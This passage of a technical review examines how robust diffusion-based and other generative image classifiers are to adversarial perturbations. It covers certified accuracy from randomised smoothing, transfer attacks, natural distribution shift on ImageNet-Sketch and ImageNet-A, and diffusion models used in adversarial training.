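where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of L2 size 0.1, the average can change by at most 0.08. With σ = 0.05, the limit is 0.68, so faint noise gives a much weaker guarantee.

The paper combines the noise levels into a limit L on how fast any class probability can change. If the classifier gives the top class probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation smaller than

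(p_A − p_B) / 2L

can change the prediction, because the top probability can fall and the other can rise by at most L times the size of the perturbation.

Since p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, the guarantee never extends beyond an L2 size of 0.39. The guaranteed size averaged 0.156, which is less than one brightness step when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The proof therefore confirms some robustness, but not the 76.95% reported at an L2 limit of 0.5.

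### Certificates from randomised smoothing

To obtain larger guarantees, Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the top label wins at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label gets at most p_B, the prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

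R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. In practice, the shares come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

An ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so it classifies noisy copies poorly. Chen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the likelihood of an image that is already noisy, using only noise levels above the image's own. In their better version, the network first denoises the image without a class label. It then adds more noise and predicts this first result again under each class. The noisy copy counts as a vote for the class with the smallest error.

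The table shows certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so under any perturbation up to the stated L2 distance. DensePure, the previous best method, denoises each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
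| Smoothed ordinary network | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The amount of noise varies across the results for the noised diffusion classifier. Its clean accuracy was 91.2% for the first three distances and 77.3% for the last. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it had a certified accuracy of 38.3% at a distance of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 54.4%.

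The certificates show that no future attack within an L2 limit of 0.5 can push this classifier's accuracy much below 70.7% on these images. So at least one diffusion-based classifier appears more robust than the 2021 classifier for some reason other than weak attacks.

But the certified classifier is not the Robust Diffusion Classifier, so its certificates don't verify that method's 75.67% result. Much of the protection comes from the vote, which also helps ordinary networks. The generative model contributes by classifying noisy images well without extra training. A certificate for an L2 distance of 0.5 covers an L-infinity limit of only about 2.3 brightness steps, far below eight.

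The guarantee is expensive as well. The best version uses 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, which comes to 100 million network evaluations per image. (The paper gives a billion, which does not match these settings.)

### Attacks made on another network

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 82.81% on CIFAR-10 for a classifier based on Stable Diffusion, at an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or almost 13 brightness steps. This figure isn't directly comparable to the Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% at a smaller limit, because the two tests measure different things. All the attacked images in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* came from attacks on a separate network, a ResNet50, and these attacks never used the diffusion classifier's own gradients or outputs.

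Such a transfer attack tests whether perturbations made for one classifier also fool another. A classifier that is easy to attack directly can still pass this test because it makes different mistakes from the first one. The diffusion classifier correctly classified 42.30% of the 1,024 test images after projected gradient descent and 79.52% after AutoAttack, at the same limit. AutoAttack is normally stronger, but here it was aimed at the ResNet50, and its perturbations evidently transferred less well. Neither figure measures the diffusion classifier's accuracy under a direct attack.

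The paper also describes a form of adversarial training for generative classifiers. The training starts from the classifier that scored 79.52% and uses attacked images with their correct labels to lower the denoising error under the correct class. This raised accuracy from 42.30% to 70.02% on images attacked with projected gradient descent, and from 79.52% to 82.81% on those attacked with AutoAttack.

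The training attacks targeted the fixed ResNet50, whereas in standard adversarial training they target the network being trained and change as it improves. The classifier may therefore have learned to handle only perturbations that suit the ResNet50. The training also did not directly raise the error under wrong classes. Accuracy peaked after 200 steps, and by 3,000 steps accuracy against L-infinity attacks was lower than before training. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* chooses the stopping point by test accuracy, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

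Pope and colleagues did not attack class decisions in their adversarially trained Glow, so it is still unknown whether adversarial training protects a generative classifier's decisions from direct attacks.

### Natural distribution shift

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* found that generative classifiers are more robust to natural distribution shift, meaning changes in the images, such as bad weather or a different artistic style, that nobody optimised to fool the classifier.

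The 2021 classifier had only a narrow advantage of this kind. On CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage, it was right 76.24% of the time, compared with 74.42% for an ordinary network with similar training. Its advantage came from the noise-based kinds, as one would expect from a model trained to remove noise. Without them, it was right 75.71% of the time, compared with 80.21% for the ordinary network.

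The VAR study compared several kinds of generative classifier on the same 100 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same kinds of object. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet misclassified them. These are called "natural adversarial examples", but the photographs are unaltered, so the dataset does not measure resistance to perturbations.

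| Classifier | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, discriminative | 92.14% | 50.3% | 6.8% |
| ViT-B/16, discriminative | 94.20% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/32, discriminative | 91.92% | 55.2% | 14.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.30% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| MeanFlow classifier | 50.30% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| VAR classifier, basic | 83.30% | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| VAR classifier, improved | 89.32% | 34.0% | 10.0% |
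| Flow classifier of Mackowiak and colleagues | 51.12% | 14.6% | 3.2% |

The diffusion classifier did almost as well on sketches as the best discriminative network, while the VAR and flow classifiers did much worse. All of these generative classifiers model images given their class, so the study attributes the diffusion classifier's result to denoising training, not to the generative objective.

This inference is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of denoising training, because the models also differ in architecture and in how they represent images. The MeanFlow model also learns from mixtures of images and noise, yet it scored only 3.9% on sketches. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because MeanFlow classified ordinary photographs poorly too. The diffusion classifier's lead over most discriminative networks is also uncertain. With about 1,000 sketches,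 its 1.7-point lead over ViT-B/16 is within the margin of error, while its lead of almost 20 points over the VAR classifiers is not.

Fine-tuning the VAR classifier to raise an image's likelihood under the correct label and lower it under a wrong one improved its ImageNet accuracy from 83.30% to 88.68%, but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 34.8%. The improved version in the table combines this fine-tuning with noise averaging and a faster search through the classes. The diffusion classifier needs 89 times as much computation as this version.

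### Diffusion models in adversarial training

Diffusion models can also make discriminative classifiers more robust. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on features taken from inside a diffusion network at a chosen noise level. It reports good robustness without adversarial training of the classifier. The method does not compare class likelihoods, and its results support Chen and colleagues' suspicion that models learn robust features from denoising.

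A second approach uses diffusion models to generate extra images for adversarial training. The table by Chen and colleagues includes a network trained this way, based on a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, which has 70.90% robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks. Ordinary networks typically score close to 0% at the same perturbation limit. The network takes about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 1.43 seconds for the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

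*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) extends this approach by also training the classifier's internal features to align with those of a diffusion model. Combining this alignment with generated images consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. According to the paper, competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.
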